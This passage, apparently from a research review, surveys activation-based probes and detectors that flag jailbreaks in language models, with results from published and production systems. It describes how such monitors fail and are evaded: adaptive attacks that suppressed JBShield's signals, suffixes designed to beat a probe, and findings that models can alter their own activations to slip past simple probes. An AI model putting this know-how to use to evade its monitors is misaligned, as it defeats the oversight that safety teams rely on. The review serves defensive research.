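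When the detector read Llama-3-8B, its weighted average F1 across ten test sets was 0.888, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, a separate model trained to recognise harmful text. F1 penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. WildGuard did better on all three sets of jailbreaks, scoring 0.978 to the detector's 0.943 on one of them. The detector's narrow overall lead comes mainly from ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, where it scored 0.804 and WildGuard scored 0.707.

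With Llama-2-7B, the detector averaged only 0.752. It scored 0.649 on the largest set of attacks, and on another set it did worse than checking whether the model refused. The method needs no training in the usual sense, but Yin and colleagues tuned it for each model, and the number of scores it combined in its average ranged from 38 in one model to 875 in another.

Like the robust heads, the detector could respond more to the style of jailbreaks than to harm. Yin and colleagues give one example that suggests otherwise, though a single prompt can't settle the question. In a role-play prompt asking for a copyrighted film script, the words naming the film and the script raised the detector's score in all three models they examined, while the role-play text had mixed effects.

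### Harmfulness at the request's own tokens

Because an appended suffix can't change the residual stream at the request's tokens, a detector that scores harmfulness there should give those tokens the same scores whatever the suffix contains. Nothing in the prompt marks where the request ends, however, so the detector has to read every token and combine the scores. Two simple ways to do this are

average score = (1/*n*) Σ *s*(*j*)

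highest score = max *s*(*j*)

where *s*(*j*) is the score at token *j* and *n* is the number of tokens. A suffix can lower the average by adding many low-scoring tokens, but it can't lower the maximum. If the highest score in the bare request is above the threshold, it stays above the threshold with any suffix. The same is true of the highest average over a short window of tokens.

No published study appears to have tested a detector built specifically to read harmfulness at the request's tokens. The nearest evidence comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, in which Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes are small classifiers that read the model's activations, in this case from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash at every token of the prompt.

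The table compares three of these probes. The first two are linear probes trained in the same way, but one averages its scores over the whole prompt and the other takes the highest value of a moving average. The third, which the researchers selected for further tests, is more complex and takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens.

| | Linear, whole-prompt average | Linear, highest moving average | Selected probe |
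|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| Short requests with known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Requests in long contexts | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Long contexts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% |
| Conversations about cybersecurity | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% |

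Adding known jailbreaks made requests much harder for the averaging probe to detect but easier for the other two. We would expect this if extra text can dilute an average but can't lower a maximum. The results therefore support reading every token. They don't directly test the guarantee against suffixes, because the jailbreaks included appended suffixes but the results aren't broken down by type.

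Rewriting a request as a story removes the original words, so the causal mask offers no protection. The researchers had checked that the model gave harmful answers to the rewritten requests, but the selected probe missed 42.5% of them. A role-play introduction placed before the request could also lower the scores at the request's tokens.

Averaging token scores and taking their maximum both cause problems in long contexts. The long harmless prompts in this study averaged more than 900,000 tokens. If 100 harmful tokens each score 5 and the rest score 0, the average over 900,000 tokens is about 0.0006. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but any harmless passage can then cause a false alarm. If each ten-token passage had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one, and the passages were independent, a 1,000-token prompt would set off a false alarm about 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt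 about 59% of the time.

One probe in the study missed none of the attacks in long contexts but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Another probe, trained directly on long prompts, struck a good balance between missed attacks and false alarms, but training it took 22 times the resources. The selected probe performed nearly as well after training only on short prompts.

### Abnormal activations

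A detector can also look for signs of the attack itself. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* trains a lightweight classifier on residual-stream activations and attention outputs to separate jailbreaks from benign prompts. A classifier like this may learn the style of the jailbreaks in its training data and so flag harmless questions that use the same template. Bosco and Srinivasan guard against this by training their own detector on both harmful and harmless requests in jailbreak templates, so that it can't use the template to tell them apart.

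JBShield, a defence from 2025, measured a signal of harm and a signal of jailbreaking, each at a single layer and at the last token, and flagged an input only if both were high. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found that an adaptive attack could evade it by suppressing just one of the signals. This raised attack success on Llama-3-8B from a reported 0% to as much as 53.4%.

Their replacement measures how closely the residual stream aligns with the refusal direction in three layers (18, 25 and 32) and at the last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers for each prompt. It then measures how far the prompt lies from typical harmless prompts and from typical harmful ones, and keeps the smaller distance:

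*M* = min(*d*<sub>harmless</sub>, *d*<sub>harmful</sub>)

Both are Mahalanobis distances, which measure how unusual a point is given how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together. The detector flags a prompt when *M* exceeds a threshold, so it catches prompts that resemble neither group.

With one number instead of 15, the distance is the number of standard deviations from a group's average. Suppose harmful requests average 0.40 along the refusal direction with a standard deviation of 0.10, and harmless ones average −0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A jailbreak at 0.05 is 3.5 standard deviations from the harmful average and 3 from the harmless one, so *M*, the smaller distance, is 3. The detector flags it if the threshold is 2.5. A plain harmful request at 0.38 passes the detector, and the model itself has to refuse it. A jailbreak at −0.08 also passes, because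 it is close to the harmless average.

The attacks that evaded JBShield fell between the two groups at layer 18, then moved back towards the harmful group by layer 32. The new detector caught all 164 of them with a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, and 81% with one meant to flag 1%. It needed no examples of jailbreaks. At the 5% threshold it also caught 88% of standard GCG prompts, 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR's reworded requests. The original JBShield did better on all three, but it used examples of each type of attack.

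The new detector caught every harmful request in Zulu and in Base64, a text encoding. It may have flagged them only because they looked unlike the ordinary instructions that define the harmless group. If so, it would also flag a harmless question in Zulu. The main test can't show whether this happens, because its harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a standard set of English instructions.

Derya and Sunar then attacked their own detector with full knowledge of how it works. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. They attribute the difficulty to a conflict between removing the refusal signal and resembling a harmless prompt. But harmless prompts have little refusal signal themselves, so removing it should make a jailbreak look more like them. The difficulty more likely comes from having to match 15 numbers at once,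 in layers that respond differently to the same change. They also tested only one model, and the attacker could change only the text.

### Probes in deployed systems

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have developed probes for live use, and OpenAI also deploys them, according to *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026). In the systems with published details, a probe screens all traffic and a language model examines anything the probe flags as suspicious or unclear.

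*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system designed to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system uses a linear probe that reads every layer of the protected model at each token, in both the prompt and the answer. Reading the answer can help when the request is disguised, because the harmful meaning may become clear only as the model writes.

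Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe must give a score at every token. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, and a probe shouldn't learn that their opening words are harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the score over 16 tokens and weight each token's share of the training loss by

*w*(*t*) = exp(*z*(*t*)) / Σ exp(*z*(*i*)), summed over every scored token *i*

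where *z*(*t*) is the averaged score at token *t*. A token scoring 2 gets about 400 times the weight of one scoring −4. The probe can then rate a harmless opening as harmless at almost no cost. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange is heavily penalised, as it should be, since a single alarm would interrupt the answer.

A probe using all layers let roughly 1.4% of attacks succeed in an offline test on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. Probes that used fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.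 The offline test cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so it can't show whether the probe would handle the very long prompts that defeated some of Google DeepMind's probes.

In the final system, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to the Haiku classifier, and the system uses a weighted combination of their scores to decide whether to block. During a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a Haiku-sized classifier on all traffic.

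Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets the model to answer all eight target questions in enough detail. Testers of the preceding version found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate we would expect about 1.7 in 198,000, so one isn't clear evidence that the new system is more robust. It does seem about as robust while using much less computation. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the preceding version either, but experts working outside the programme did.

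Google DeepMind's selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. This measure counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as much as missed attacks, so the error can be low even when a probe misses many attacks. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Sending only the 8% of prompts with unclear probe scores to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

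Deployed probes also need maintenance. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe is tied to how one version of a model arranges its activations. Fine-tuning the model, or compressing it to run more cheaply, could change that arrangement without updating the probe to match.

### False alarms on real traffic

A detector's threshold can fail even if the model never changes. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors, including HiddenDetect and a linear probe, on four models and 12 types of jailbreak. They set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users.

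The MTK detector compares a prompt with stored harmless and malicious examples in each layer. It flagged between 12% and 27% of the real users' prompts, depending on the model. The linear probe flagged about 20% on Llama-2-7B. Real prompts are messier than the curated examples used to build these detectors, which is evidently why the detectors flagged so many.

Setting the threshold on real traffic brings false alarms back down to an acceptable rate, but the detectors then miss many more jailbreaks of some types, including types with a high AUROC. Suppose every attack of one type scores higher than 97% of harmless prompts but lower than the other 3%. The AUROC for that type is 0.97, yet a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts catches none of the attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the detection rate for each type of jailbreak at a low false-positive rate measured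 on realistic traffic.

Some detectors rely on stored examples. In tests that changed these examples, adding ones that resembled one type of jailbreak could improve detection of that type while reducing detection of others. Results from a single set of examples may therefore depend partly on luck.

Harmless requests that sound dangerous are a particular problem for these detectors. On a test set of such requests, Yin and colleagues' detector passed only 42% when it read Llama-3-8B's internal representations. The model itself answered only 33%. A detector that reads refusal-related activity may well share the model's tendency to refuse too much.

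### Attackers who target the monitor

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) shows that attackers can optimise activations to evade many kinds of monitor while the model still behaves harmfully. In response, Derya and Sunar's detector checks several layers and tokens together. Monitors can also read activations at the request's own tokens, so that part of the evidence comes from before the suffix, where the suffix can't change it. Other researchers combine a probe with a classifier that reads only the text, hoping that one attack won't fool both.

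*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) suggests why combining a probe with a text classifier might help. It tested a probe at one layer of Qwen3-4B on prompt injections, with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. The probe caught every ordinary attack but only 47.5% of those with a suffix designed to evade it. A separate text classifier caught 62.5% of the ordinary attacks and 60.0% of those with the suffix.

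If the two detectors' errors were independent, flagging anything that set off either one would catch about 79% of the adapted attacks (1 − 0.525 × 0.40), but the false alarm rate would rise to nearly 10%. The detectors would probably catch fewer attacks from someone who knew about both, since the suffix in the experiment targeted only the probe. Anthropic's data give some support for combining a probe with a text classifier. On its collection of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other.

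Like attackers, models may be able to alter their own activations. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* found that they can do this well enough to evade simple probes. A jailbreak might be able to exploit this ability, but testing that would require a separate experiment.

### Steering and training

Once a detector flags a prompt, the system can block it or change the model's activations so that the model refuses. Bosco and Srinivasan tested the second option on Falcon-Mamba-7B, the model without attention. When their probe fired, they added the refusal direction to the activations throughout the answer. This cut the success rate of one readable jailbreak from 98% to 5%. It also cut the success rate of an adversarial suffix designed with the defence in mind from 15% to 1%, and the probe fired on all 100 of those prompts.

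However, the steering added no protection of its own, since returning a fixed refusal whenever the probe fired worked just as well. The defence therefore depends entirely on its detector, which the same adaptive attack weakened on a transformer. Bosco and Srinivasan also found that the direction that best detected harm did not control refusal when they amplified it.

Circuit breakers, introduced in 2024, are a training method that teaches a model to divert harmful representations before they can produce a harmful answer. This is called "representation rerouting", but it changes content, not attention weights. An attacker has no separate detector to evade. But as Derya and Sunar note, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) broke both released circuit-breaker models with a 100% success rate by manipulating the vectors fed into the model. Someone who can only type text into a chat window can't do that,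 so the result matters most for models whose weights are public.

### Attack effects and detector types

The table shows how each effect of an attack is likely to influence four types of detector, including the attention monitors from the previous section. M marks a measured result, and I marks an inference from how the model works or from related experiments. Most of the measurements come from one or two models. Three of the measurements for attention and adaptive attacks come from studies of prompt injection and are labelled as such.

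| Effect of the attack | Attention weights | Refusal or harm at the last tokens | Harmfulness at the request's tokens | Abnormal activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A suffix draws attention from the request | Visible (I) | Refusal signal weakened (M) | Unchanged (I) | 88% of GCG prompts caught (M) |
| Text before the request changes its content | May look normal (I) | Refusal signal weakened (M) | May be weakened (I) | 72% of AutoDAN prompts caught (M) |
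| The request is reworded | May look normal (I) | Refusal signal weaker and later (M) | 42.5% of requests rewritten as stories missed by a probe reading all tokens (M) | 58% of PAIR prompts caught (M) |
| The request is in a language the model handles badly | May look normal (I) | Little readable harm in late layers (M) | Probably weak (I) | All Zulu attacks caught (M); false alarms likely (I) |
| Harmless text makes the prompt very long | Near-chance detection of prompt injection (M) | Probably weakened (I) | 99% missed with an average, 3% with the selected probe (M) | False alarms possible (I) |
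| A competing signal favours answering | May look normal (I) | Refusal signal can stay strong (M) | Unchanged if the text comes after the request (I) | Missed if only refusal is measured (I) |
| The attacker targets the detector | 66% to 100% of prompt injections missed (M) | Up to 53% attack success against JBShield (M); 52.5% of prompt injections missed by a one-layer probe (M) | Safe from suffixes but not from rewording (I) | 7% attack success (M) |
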